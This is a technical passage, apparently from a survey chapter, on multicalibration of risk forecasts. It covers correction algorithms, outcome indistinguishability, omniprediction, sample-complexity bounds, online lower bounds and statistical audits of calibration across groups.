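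1/(mα²)

corrections. Suppose that the smallest group contains 5% of the population, the tolerance is 10 points, and the procedure skips sets with less than 1% of a group's members. Then m is 0.0005 and the limit is 200,000 corrections. For multiaccuracy m is 0.05 and the limit is 2,000. The number of groups appears in neither limit. A longer list of groups means more searching but doesn't raise the maximum number of corrections.

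These figures assume that the analyst can measure every gap exactly. When the gaps are estimated from a sample, standard sample-size formulas do not directly apply, because they assume a list of sets fixed in advance, while each correction affects which sets the procedure examines next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make it safe to reuse the same sample by applying techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much the procedure's answers reveal about any one case.

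The finished forecaster consists of the starting forecasts and a list of corrections of the form "if the person is in this group and the current forecast is in this interval, add this amount". Its size depends on the number of corrections and on how hard it is to check whether someone is in a group, not on how complicated the true rates are.

Calibrating an existing model in this way increases its squared error at most slightly, provided the analyst adds the model's own level sets (the sets of cases given the same forecast) to the list of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that corrections that change the forecasts substantially bring them closer to the true rates.

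### Four equal cells

A small example of multiaccuracy shows how corrections interfere with each other. Two groups, A and B, divide a population into four cells of equal size. Every forecast starts at 30%. The last column gives the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true rates.

| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% | |
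| Starting forecast | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.04 |
| After correcting B | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 0.02 |
| After correcting A | 40% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.015 |

At the start, the average forecast is right in A, where the event rate is 30%, and 20 points too low in B, where the event rate is 50%. Adding 20 points in B raises the average forecast in A to 40%, which is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points in A then lowers the average forecast in B to 45%, which is 5 points too low. Each correction makes the average forecast wrong in the other group, but the squared distance still falls by μΔ² each time, first by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 and then by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005.

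The gaps keep halving, and the forecasts approach 43.3%, 16.7%, 56.7% and 30%. The averages in A and B are then right, although the forecast is wrong in every cell. The fourth cell belongs to neither group, so the procedure never corrects it and its forecast stays 20 points too high. The average forecast over the whole population is also wrong, at 36.7% instead of 30%. If the analyst adds the whole population to the list, the forecasts approach the true rates in all four cells. This works here because the true rate is 10% for everyone plus 40 points for members of B, so corrections to those two groups can reproduce it exactly.

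Corrections to level sets do better here. After the correction in B, some members of A have a forecast of 50%, which is right, and the others have a forecast of 30%. The others make up the "A only" cell, whose event rate is 10%. The procedure lowers only their forecasts, so two corrections are enough to calibrate the forecasts in both groups. It can do this because the forecasts separated two cells that the list of groups did not. The forecasts are now exactly right in three of the four cells, and the squared distance is 0.01. The fourth cell will keep its forecast of 30% until someone lists a group that contains it.

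### Finding the group to correct

Correcting a group's forecasts takes only simple arithmetic, but finding a group that needs correction can be very hard. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 438,480 groups defined by four of them, such as women over 65 who smoke and live alone, and about 200 trillion defined by any number of them. Checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, observe that practical implementations seldom cover more than two or three protected variables, which leaves large parts of the population unexamined. They add that corrections based on a handful of cases may fit noise.

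Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in learning theory. The learner receives a class of simple rules and a set of cases with labels between −1 and 1. If some rule in the class correlates with the labels by more than a given amount, the learner must return a function that also correlates with them, though possibly much less. It is "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" because a slight correlation is enough.

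A weak agnostic learner can find the next correction. For a forecast value v, the analyst first makes sure that v is right on average across the cases that received it. The analyst then labels each of these cases with half the difference between forecast and outcome, and labels all other cases 0. If the forecasts at v are wrong on average for some group, membership of that group correlates with the labels. The learner then returns a function that also correlates with the labels, though it need not describe any group on the list. Shifting the forecasts slightly in the direction this function indicates reduces the squared error.

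Conversely, an analyst can solve a learning problem by treating the labels as outcomes, making multicalibrated forecasts of them, and returning +1 where the forecast is positive and −1 where it is negative. If the labels average clearly above zero in some group, the forecasts there must too, so their signs correlate with the labels.

Agnostic learning is hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case time for multicalibration must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups, so no method can always avoid a slow search. A guarantee for "all groups that a simple rule can define" therefore depends on how well the learner finds the groups where forecasts are miscalibrated.

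Sometimes the groups are not known. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, study populations in which the groups are clusters of similar people, and a person's features show only how likely they are to belong to each cluster. Their method calibrates forecasts on all plausible clusterings at once. Over T cases, its total calibration error grows like T^(1/2), compared with T^(2/3) for finding the clusters first and then calibrating within them. The method works even if the clusters are too close together to identify.

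### Boosting with a single rounding step

The correction procedure is a form of boosting, which combines many weak rules, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues found in *Omnipredictors* (2021) that some older boosting algorithms designed for classification already produce multicalibrated forecasts. A later variant splits the cases into level sets, each containing cases with the same forecast, and fits a regression model in each set to replace the old forecasts. It repeats this until the squared error stops falling.

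All these methods round the forecasts to a grid at every step. A coarse grid makes the forecasts imprecise, while a fine one leaves too few cases in each interval to measure a gap. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, September 2026) analysed a method that rounds only once, at the end. The method follows an idea that Tax and colleagues had tested on real data. At each step, a learner fits a new forecast to the outcomes, using the current forecast as an extra feature. The method stops when a step lowers the mean squared error by less than a chosen amount α. If each fit is the best available, at most 1/α steps can lower the error by α or more.

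The guarantee depends on which changes the learner can make in one round. If it can shift the forecasts of any group, the final forecasts are multiaccurate. If it can also limit the shift to group members whose current forecasts lie in a given interval, the final forecasts are multicalibrated after rounding. The proof resembles the earlier one. If the final forecasts had a large enough error for some group and interval, one more shift would lower the squared error by at least α, so the method would not have stopped.

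With K intervals of equal width, the multicalibration error, weighted by population share, is at most K√α + 1/K. Getting this bound down to 0.1 with 20 intervals requires an α of 0.00000625, which allows up to 160,000 rounds. If the learner can shift all of a group's intervals in one round, some up and others down, the bound improves to √α + 1/K. An α of 0.0025 is then enough to reach 0.1, in at most 400 rounds. But a learner that can make a wider range of changes needs more data to avoid fitting noise. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon acknowledge that their method moves the problems caused by rounding elsewhere and does not eliminate them.

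They also show that the final rounding is necessary. In their example, a feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This range is divided into very thin strips, and the true rate alternates from strip to strip between slightly above x and slightly below it, say by 10 points. A learner that fits straight lines cannot follow the strips, so its forecasts are approximately x. Almost every exact forecast value then belongs to a single strip, and the calibration error is close to 10 points. After rounding, each forecast value covers many strips, and their errors cancel.

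### Telling forecasts from real outcomes

Multicalibration has an equivalent formulation that doesn't mention groups. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical board that audits a program's forecasts of five-year survival. Each patient file the board receives contains either the patient's real outcome or one simulated using the forecast probability. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if no test from a permitted collection accepts real files noticeably more or less often than simulated ones.

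A short calculation connects this to calibration. For a given patient, let w be 1 if the test accepts the file only when the event happened, −1 if it accepts the file only when the event did not happen, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference. Then

P(test accepts a real file) − P(test accepts a simulated file) = E[w · (Y − p(X))].

If the board does not see the forecasts, w can depend only on the features. The right-hand side then measures errors in group averages, so passing all such tests is equivalent to multiaccuracy. If each file also shows the patient's forecast, w can depend on both the features and the forecast, and passing all the tests is equivalent to multicalibration. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) mentions a third case, tests that use the forecast but not the features. By the same calculation, this case corresponds to probability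 calibration.

One useful test on the thousand cases with a forecast of 30% accepts a file if the person belongs to group A and the event happened. It accepts 20% of the real files but only 15% of the simulated ones, because group A has 200 real events and only 150 simulated ones. If the forecasts are changed to 40% in A and 20% in B, the test accepts 20% of the real files and 20% of the simulated ones.

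Dwork and colleagues also consider two boards with more access, one that may query the program for forecasts about any other patient and one that may read its code. They construct forecasters that pass even these boards' tests, but the programs can be very large. For the first two levels of access, the program's size grows only in proportion to the complexity of the tests and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted difference in acceptance rates. When each test can make up to q queries, the bound on the program's size contains the factor q raised to a power of order 1/ε². Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about computation, that programs for the two higher levels cannot always stay small. Queries therefore give auditors more power, and they argue that if courts use risk scores, auditors should be able to query the program as well as see its past forecasts.

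Forecasts can pass every efficient test and still differ from the true probabilities. If half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, a 50% forecast for every patient still passes as long as no efficient computation can distinguish the two groups.

### One forecast for many decisions

The same probability often informs several decisions. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, the chance that someone has an infectious disease matters both for going out for a stroll and for working in a nursing home, but a mistake does far more harm in the nursing home. Developers usually train a separate classifier for each weighting of errors, because one cannot replace another. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with two features, x₁ and x₂, and an event rate of x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If the threshold for acting is a 50% risk, a person should act when x₁ ≥ x₂. If the threshold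 is 20%, they should act when 4x₁ ≥ x₂. These boundaries are different lines, so a classifier trained only on the first cannot be used to find the second.

An omnipredictor is a single forecaster that serves all these purposes. A loss function measures how bad each action is for each outcome, and a user takes the action that would be best under their loss function if the forecast were correct. A forecaster is an omnipredictor for a family of loss functions and a class of rival rules if, for every loss function in the family, the user's expected loss is at most slightly above that of the best rival. The forecaster must be fixed before the loss function is known, even though the rival can be chosen to suit it.

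*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) presents two facts from which this follows for multicalibrated forecasts. Both compare real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the forecasts:

user's loss on real outcomes = user's loss on simulated outcomes
≤ rival's loss on simulated outcomes = rival's loss on real outcomes.

The first equality follows from calibration. Everyone with forecast v receives the same action, and the event rate among them is v both in reality and in the simulation. The inequality holds because the forecasts are the true probabilities in the simulation, so no rule can do better there than acting on them. The last equality follows from multiaccuracy. For example, the loss of a rule that treats exactly the members of group G depends only on how many events occur inside and outside G. Multiaccuracy makes these numbers the same in reality and in the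 simulation, provided the list of groups also includes the whole population.

Van Calster and colleagues showed that acting on moderately calibrated forecasts is at least as good as treating everyone or no one. If the group averages are right too, acting on the forecasts is also at least as good as treating exactly the members of any group on the list. This does not hold for the constant forecast of 30%, since treating only group A was better at a threshold of 35%.

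For rules that choose between two actions, probability calibration and multiaccuracy are therefore enough. Gopalan and colleagues prove that full multicalibration extends the guarantee to all convex loss functions that do not change too abruptly, and to rivals that are weighted sums of functions from the class. The guarantee also holds within each subpopulation if the list includes the necessary intersections of groups. It can fail for non-convex loss functions and for rivals that apply a cut-off to functions in the class.

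Good decisions do not require calibration, however. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, October 2026) constructs an omnipredictor whose average forecast differs from the event rate by at least 25 percentage points. Suppose that the event is certain for half of the cases and impossible for the rest, and that no rival can tell the halves apart. A forecast of 50% for every case then does about as well as any rival. Raising the forecast to 100% where the event is certain corrects those forecasts and leaves the others unchanged, so the decisions cannot get worse, but the average forecast is now 75% and the event rate is 50%.

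Calibration becomes necessary if users also want to know how much better their decisions are than a rival's. Casacuberta and colleagues study a stronger condition, under which the difference between the two losses must be about the same on real outcomes as on simulated ones, so that users can work it out from the forecasts. They prove that this condition is equivalent to a form of calibration combined with multiaccuracy, as long as some available action gives the same loss whatever happens. Earlier work had already shown that multicalibration is necessary and sufficient for a different strengthening, swap omniprediction. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) defines the corresponding error measure, which takes the worst group separately at each forecast value and adds up the results.

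## How much data group-wise calibration requires

Multicalibration takes much more data than probability calibration because an analyst who corrects forecasts in many groups has to estimate many event rates from one sample. In theory, keeping the error to 1 percentage point takes roughly 1,000,000 cases for multicalibration and roughly 10,000 for probability calibration.

These figures describe the worst case. A learner receives n independent cases from an unknown population and must produce, with probability at least two thirds, a forecaster whose multicalibration error is at most ε. The data requirement is the smallest n that suffices for every population and every list of groups of a given size, so a particular hospital or bank may need less. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are better for comparing tasks than for planning a study.

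### From 10,000 cases to a million

A learner who needs only probability calibration can forecast the sample's event rate for everyone. The standard error of that rate is at most 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point for 10,000 cases. About 1/ε² cases are therefore enough to keep the calibration error to around ε, and no method needs fewer in the worst case.

A fixed list of k groups divides the population into at most 2^k cells, according to which groups a person belongs to. The learner can estimate the event rate in each cell and use it as the forecast for everyone in that cell. With n cases in total, each cell contains n/2^k on average, so the typical error is of order √(2^k/n), and about 2^k/ε² cases are enough to reduce it to ε. This number still grows only like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, but each additional group can double it.

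*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* showed in April 2026 that about 1/ε³ cases are necessary and sufficient if the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks. That many are sufficient because of the same trade-off as in the minimax argument for sequences. With K forecast values and n cases, rounding causes an error of order 1/K and chance causes an error of order √(K/n). Both are of order ε when K is 1/ε and n is 1/ε³.

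| Task, with ε = 1% | Formula | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Probability calibration | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| 3 fixed groups, cell by cell | 2³/ε² | 80,000 |
| 10 fixed groups, cell by cell | 2¹⁰/ε² | 10,240,000 |
| A list that may grow with 1/ε | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |

At this accuracy, going cell by cell is cheaper for up to six groups. Beyond that, the length of the list has surprisingly little effect on the amount of data. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give a method that needs about

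(1/ε + log|G|)/ε²

cases, where |G| is the number of groups. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so a million groups add only 140,000 cases to the 1,000,000 from the first term.

Small groups require more data because the multicalibration error weights gaps by population share. To guarantee a calibration error of at most 1 point within a group containing a tenth of the population, the learner would need an ε of 0.1%, and therefore a billion cases. Averaging squared gaps instead of absolute ones changes the exponent from 3 to 3/2 but saves no data, because a gap of 1 point then counts as 0.0001, and 0.0001^(−3/2) is again a million.

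### Why fewer cases are not enough

The proof of the lower bound uses a population with m equally common types of case, where m is about 1/ε. The event rate rises from each type to the next. A code determines which of these rates are shifted by an amount of order 1/m, and the learner knows every possible code but not which one was used.

Without groups, a forecaster could ignore the code by pooling types, as the constant forecast of 30% pooled groups A and B. The groups in the proof detect such pooling anywhere on the staircase. Because the rates only rise, the types for which a forecast v is too high are exactly those below some point on the staircase. A small collection of groups, whose number grows only like a power of log(1/ε), can be combined to approximate every such set. A forecaster who is nearly calibrated in all of these groups must therefore be close to the true rate for most types,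 with an average distance of at most about log m times the multicalibration error.

Such forecasts reveal the code. Any two of the possible staircases differ by about 1/m on average, so forecasts that are closer than that to the truth fit only one of them. The number of possible codes grows exponentially with m, which means that the learner has recovered about m bits of information. A single case contributes very little towards this, because shifting an event rate by 1/m changes the distribution of one outcome by an amount of information of order 1/m². Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then implies that the learner needs at least about

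m · m² = m³

cases. With an ε of 1%, there are about 100 steps, and locating each one to within a percentage point takes about 10,000 cases.

The proof uses a simple population, with one feature and an event rate that rises with it. The groups are more contrived because they are designed to prevent pooling. A short list of age bands and clinics may allow plenty of pooling, in which case the learner needs less data.

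### From ε^(−7) to ε^(−3)

The first algorithms were far from this limit. Converted to the same error measure, the original correction procedure of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about ε^(−7) cases, which is 100 trillion for an error of 1%. In 2022 Gupta and colleagues reduced the exponent to 4, or 100 million cases, with a learner that goes through the sample one case at a time, forecasting each outcome before seeing it. Their method would work even if an adversary chose the cases. To forecast new cases, the learner picks at random one of the forecasting rules it used along the way. Two other methods, from 2022 and 2023, were designed for different error measures and have exponents of 8 and 10 after conversion. In 2025 Noarov and colleagues published a sequential algorithm that reduced the exponent to 3.

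The methods with exponents 3 and 4 produced randomised forecasters, so two patients with identical records could receive different risks. The best deterministic method needed about ε^(−6) cases. Noarov and Roth use a small example to show why a learner cannot always make the random draws once and keep the results. The event never happens for half of the cases and always happens for the other half. For the first type, the forecaster states 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise states 2/3. For the second type, these probabilities are reversed. A third of the cases with a forecast of 1/3 belong to the second type, so their event rate is 1/3 and the forecast is calibrated. The forecast of 2/3 is calibrated for the same reason. But if the forecaster draws one number for each type and keeps it, the calibration error is at least 1/6 whichever numbers it draws.

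Fixing the draws does no harm if every combination of features is rare, because the many small errors largely cancel. For very common combinations, the learner can estimate the event rate directly. Handling rare and common combinations separately, with a cut-off between them, would take about ε^(−5) cases. Noarov and Roth avoid the cut-off by computing a confidence interval for the event rate of every combination in the sample and allowing only forecasts near that interval. More common combinations have narrower intervals, so their forecasts can vary less and fixing them changes little. The resulting forecaster is deterministic and still needs only about ε^(−3) cases.

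Probability calibration combined with multiaccuracy is enough for users who choose between two actions, and it requires less data. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) proved in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that it takes about ε^(−5/2) cases with a randomised forecaster and, for lists of moderate length, about ε^(−8/3) with a deterministic one. At 1%, that is about 100,000 and 215,000 cases. Randomisation saves data because the forecaster rounds each forecast at random to one of the two nearest permitted values, with odds that leave the average unchanged. If the learner spaces the K values suitably, the errors from neighbouring intervals mostly cancel, and the rounding error falls from order 1/K to order 1/K². The learner then needs only about 1/√ε values, and setting √(K/n) equal to ε gives ε^(−5/2).

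### Lists too long to go through

The methods that attain ε^(−3) go through the groups one by one, which is impossible if the list contains, say, every group that a small decision tree can define. The number of groups is also a poor measure of the size of such lists. Learning theorists instead use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d for which the groups can pick out every subset of some set of d cases. Groups of the form "everyone over a certain age" have dimension 1, because any such group that contains the younger of two people also contains the older. Age ranges have dimension 2, because they can pick out any subset of two people of different ages, but a range that contains the youngest and oldest of three people also contains the one in between. A list of a million groups has dimension at most 19, because picking out every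 subset of 20 cases takes 2²⁰ groups, slightly more than a million.

A learner that cannot list the groups may still be able to search them with an empirical risk minimisation (ERM) oracle. The learner submits cases with positive and negative weights, and the oracle returns the group whose membership best matches the signs of the weights, with larger weights counting more. Software for fitting classifiers can serve as the oracle, at least approximately. In October 2026 *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* presented an oracle-based learner that needs about d/ε³ cases. Earlier oracle-based methods needed 1/ε⁷ or more. A learner that can go through the groups, or through a finite list that approximates them all, needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². For an ε of 1%, the two kinds of learner compare as follows.

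| VC dimension | Going through the groups | Oracle only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 million | 100 million |
| 10,000 | 101 million | 10 billion |

The extra factor of 1/ε comes from the way the learning algorithm searches for errors. A group's calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of gaps, one for each forecast value, whose signs are unknown in advance. With 100 forecast values, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of signs. The algorithm replaces them with fewer than 400 fixed patterns, chosen so that at least one always captures a tenth or more of the total error. With m forecast values, this fraction is 1/√m. The algorithm must therefore estimate each pattern's total √m times more precisely, which takes m times as many cases, and m is about 1/ε.

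A better search algorithm would still need this much data. The lower bound uses about 1/ε blocks of cases, each with about d combinations of features. Each combination has a hidden sign that determines whether its event rate is shifted up or down by an amount of order ε. The list of groups includes a few that match the hidden signs and would reveal them, along with exponentially many random decoys. For any query the learner can make without already knowing the signs, some decoy is at least as good an answer, so the oracle never returns one of the revealing groups. The learner therefore has to estimate about d/ε signs from data, which takes about 1/ε² cases per sign.

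This result applies when d is at least about 1/ε and the learner makes a polynomial number of calls to the oracle. It does not show that multicalibration is hard for a list with a known description, such as decision trees of a given depth, because a description would expose the revealing groups. The new algorithm is still slow by everyday standards, since it makes about d/ε⁶ calls, or 100 trillion for a dimension of 100 and an error of 1%.

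Swap multicalibration, which takes the worst group separately at each forecast value, requires about d/ε³ cases even with unlimited computing power. Under ordinary multicalibration, learning a multicalibrated forecaster is computationally easier than computing the error of an existing one for some lists of groups.

### Forecasts of several linked quantities

A hospital planning its beds might forecast the mean length of a patient's stay, its variance and the skewness caused by occasional very long stays. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, showed that such forecasts must be calibrated jointly. Suppose that half of the patients always stay one day and the others always stay two. The variance is zero within each group, so a forecast of zero is right for both. But among all the patients with that forecast, the variance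 is 1/4. No forecast of variance alone can be calibrated in both groups and in the whole population. If the hospital also forecasts the mean, the two groups receive different pairs of numbers, and a variance forecast of zero is correct among all the patients who share a pair.

Jointly calibrating k linked quantities, with k at least 2, takes about ε^(−(k+2)) cases, because a grid with 1/ε values for each quantity has ε^(−k) combinations and each combination needs about ε^(−2) cases. At ε = 1%, calibrating a mean together with the mean absolute deviation takes about 100 million cases, and calibrating a mean, variance and skewness takes about 10 billion.

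### Sequences chosen by an adversary

When an adversary chooses the outcomes, theorists usually measure the total calibration error over T days, which is T times the calibration error. The minimax argument's bound of T^(−1/3) on the calibration error therefore gives a bound of order T^(2/3) on the total. For more than two decades nobody could lower the exponent 2/3, even for probability calibration.

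Dagan and colleagues proved in 2025 that calibration error can grow more slowly than T^(2/3), but they lowered the exponent by only an unspecified and extremely small amount. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) turned their existence proof into an efficient forecaster. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. The best lower bound, also from Dagan and colleagues, is T^0.54389, so the true exponent for probability calibration remains unknown.

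These forecasters improve on T^(2/3) by sometimes stating probabilities slightly different from the ones they believe. If it has rained on 20 more days than the forecasts of 40% implied, a forecaster who knows that today's chance of rain is 38% can still state 40%, which reduces the surplus by 0.02 days on average. An honest forecaster would state 38% and has no way to reduce such surpluses.

With suitable groups, shading stops being useful. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proved in January that three groups are enough to force an error of order T^(2/3), which matches the best upper bound up to logarithms. Each day's features reveal the true chance of rain x, and x cycles through about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values between 25% and 75%. The groups depend on both x and the forecast v, as Dawid's selection rules may, and on a small margin η:

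- overshoot: v is at least x + η;
- undershoot: v is at most x − η;
- nearly honest: v is within η of x.

Every day belongs to exactly one group. Suppose there are a million days, 51 values of x spaced 1 point apart, and a margin of 0.1 points. If the forecaster shades by at least the margin on half of the days, each of those days adds an expected error of at least 0.001, always in the same direction within its group. The errors in the overshoot and undershoot groups then total at least 500 on average. Overshoots cannot cancel undershoots because they fall in separate groups.

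If the forecaster is nearly honest every day, chance variation causes the error instead. Days with different values of x never share a forecast, because the margins around those values don't overlap. Each value occurs on about 20,000 days, and the number of wet days among them typically differs from its expected value by more than 50. Over 51 values these differences total about 2,700, and the forecaster can remove at most 1,000 of that by shifting forecasts within the margin. The full proof covers forecasters who mix the two strategies and choose when to be honest based on past weather. With a margin proportional to T^(−1/3), both kinds of error grow like T^(2/3).

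The outcomes in this example are independent and their probabilities are known in advance, so they are not adversarial. The same problem would be trivial for a learner with independent cases, because forecasting x gives zero error over the population, so the proof for that setting had to use event rates unknown to the learner. In a sequence, the error also includes the chance variation in the outcomes that occur.

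Probability calibration is possible with an exponent below 2/3, so it is strictly the easier of the two problems, but the proven gap is narrow. Over a million days, ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and Dai and Fishelson's bound is about 9,500. If the lower bound for probability calibration were achievable, the second figure would fall to about 1,800.

The difference disappears if the number of groups, k, stays fixed as T grows and the groups depend only on features. The forecaster can then run a separate copy of the best method for probability calibration in each of the 2^k cells. This multiplies the error by at most 2^k, which does not affect the exponent of T. The method fails for groups such as overshoot and undershoot, because the forecaster would have to know the forecast before choosing the copy that makes it. It also fails when k grows with T, because 2^k then grows too. About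 (log T)³ groups defined by features alone are enough to restore the lower bound of T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. As with the staircase, combinations of these groups approximate every cut between low and high event rates, so the forecaster has to stay close to the true chance of rain.

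## Checking a given forecaster with limited data

A hospital that buys a risk model needs to audit its forecasts, not learn calibrated ones from scratch. An audit checks the existing forecasts against outcomes that were not used to build them. Checking one forecast value in one group takes a few hundred or a few thousand cases. Auditing many groups takes far more if some are small, and the auditor must also allow for false alarms.

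### One group and one forecast value

Suppose that 100 patients in a group received a forecast of 30%. If the forecast is right, the event rate among them still varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points.

If a forecast of 30% is calibrated, the observed rate in 100 independent cases will lie within 9 points (1.96 standard errors) of 30% about 95% of the time. An auditor who sees 38 events therefore has no strong evidence against the forecast. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a margin of 2 points requires about 2,000 cases and 1 point about 8,000.

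A result inside the margin does not show that the forecast is right. If the group's true rate is 40%, an auditor with 100 cases will still see 38 events or fewer nearly four times in ten. If it is 35%, the check misses the error about three times in four. To show that a forecast is approximately right, the auditor must choose a tolerance, say 5 points, and check whether the data rule out every larger error. A sample of 100 is too small for this because its margin is 9 points. With 2,000 cases the margin is 2 points, so an observed gap of less than 3 points rules out errors larger than 5.

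### Many checks and small cells

These margins rely on the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality is more cautious but holds for every event rate and every sample size. It bounds the probability that the observed rate in n cases misses the true rate by t or more:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For accuracy within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 when t = 0.05, which requires 738 cases. For a rate of 30%, the normal approximation would give 323, so the more cautious bound requires roughly twice as many cases.

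Now suppose the auditor makes k checks, each on one cell (the members of one group who received the same forecast value). The probability that at least one estimate is off by 5 points or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. If each check has at most a 0.05/k chance of such an error, the total is therefore at most 5%, even if the groups share patients. Each cell then needs ln(40k)/0.005 cases.

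| Simultaneous checks | Cases in each cell | Total, if the smallest cell holds 10% | Total, if it holds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 7,380 | 73,800 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 21,200 | 212,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 35,010 | 350,100 |

Going from one check to a thousand less than triples the required sample, because the sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of checks. Small cells increase it much more. If a group contains a tenth of the patients and has ten equally common forecast values, each cell holds 1% of the patients, and the auditor must collect about 212,000 cases to find 2,120 for each cell. Auditors can avoid most of this increase by sampling small groups more heavily, unless they work from routine records and cannot choose whose outcomes to collect.

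### False alarms

If an auditor makes 100 checks at the 5% level on a perfect forecaster, five will raise a false alarm on average. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid recalls how the statistician R. A. Fisher justified significance tests. Fisher argued that after a rejection, either the hypothesis is false or an improbable event has happened, and we can largely discount the second possibility. We can't discount it when one of 100 independent checks rejects, because at least one rejection is almost certain even if the forecaster is perfect.

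Running each check at the 0.05% level brings the probability of any false alarm back to at most 5%. But the margin for 100 forecasts of 30% widens from 9 to 16 percentage points, so the auditor misses more real errors.

The same problem is harder to see when an analyst chooses groups after looking at the data. Suppose the analyst checks 1,000 separate groups of 100 people, all with a correct forecast of 30%, and reports only the group with the largest gap. That gap will typically be about 15 points. A reader who thought this was the only group checked would calculate that a gap that large had a probability of less than one in a thousand if the forecast were correct. The analyst can correct for all 1,000 groups, or search for suspicious groups in one part of the data and test them on the rest. If the search produces a single group, an ordinary test on the remaining data is valid.

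### Why estimated calibration errors are too high

The calibration error averages the absolute gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies, so chance variations do not cancel. Suppose that 1,000 cases are spread evenly over ten forecast values between 5% and 95%, and that every forecast equals the true probability. Each value has 100 cases, and chance alone produces an estimated calibration error of about 0.03, although the true error is zero. If the same cases are spread over 100 values, the estimate rises to roughly 0.10.

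Wider bins reduce this noise, but they can hide miscalibration by merging forecasts whose errors cancel. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, cite a proof that every method based on bins involves this trade-off.

Estimates of multicalibration error have an additional upward bias because they take the largest of many noisy values. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that supplies the exact probabilities behind its outcomes, shows this bias by treating those probabilities as forecasts. Their true multicalibration error is zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size tested.

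An auditor can measure the bias by simulation. The auditor keeps the forecasts, then repeatedly draws artificial outcomes with the stated probabilities and recalculates the calibration error. These simulated errors show what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score on the same cases. The error on the real outcomes is evidence of miscalibration only if it exceeds nearly all the simulated errors.

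### Forecasts made in sequence

The calculations so far assume independent cases, which rules out most weather records. Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid (1993), in *On Testing the Validity of Sequential Probability Forecasts*, gave a test for Dawid's selected subsets that does not need independence. With sᵢ equal to 1 on selected days and 0 on others, the statistic is

Z = Σ sᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σ sᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

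The numerator is the number of events on the selected days minus the number the forecasts implied. As in the proof of Dawid's theorem, the errors on different days are uncorrelated under the forecaster's own distribution, so their variances add to give the sum under the square root. In a long sequence, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution and lies beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

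For the forecaster who always states 30% in the Markov weather, the forecasts imply 6 wet days among the first 20 days after rain, with a variance of 20 × 0.21 = 4.2. If 13 of those days are wet, Z is (13 − 6)/2.05 = 3.4. Twenty such days are enough to expose the error, and they occur within about ten weeks. The test detects only errors in the average over the selected days, so the auditor must think to select days after rain.

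### Searching for any miscalibrated group

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, designed a test that needs no list of groups. Its null hypothesis is full conditional calibration up to a tolerance, meaning the forecast is within, say, 2.5 points of the true event rate for every combination of features. A rejection means a miscalibrated group exists, but the test does not have to identify it. The auditor looks for forecasts that are too low as follows.

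1. Split the audit data. On one part, fit several models that predict the residual (the outcome minus the forecast) from the features and the forecast.
2. Take the cases in the other part with positive predicted residuals, and order them from the highest to the lowest.
3. Go down the list, subtracting the forecast and the tolerance from each outcome, multiplying the result by the predicted residual, and keeping a running total. Record the highest total that any of the models reaches.
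4. Simulate outcomes whose probabilities equal the forecasts plus the tolerance, and repeat step 3 many times with these. Reject the hypothesis if the real maximum exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

If the models roughly identify a miscalibrated group, its members appear near the top of the list. The total rises steeply as the auditor goes through them, then levels off or falls, and the position of the peak indicates the group's size. A test that adds up errors over the whole population would dilute the signal from a small group.

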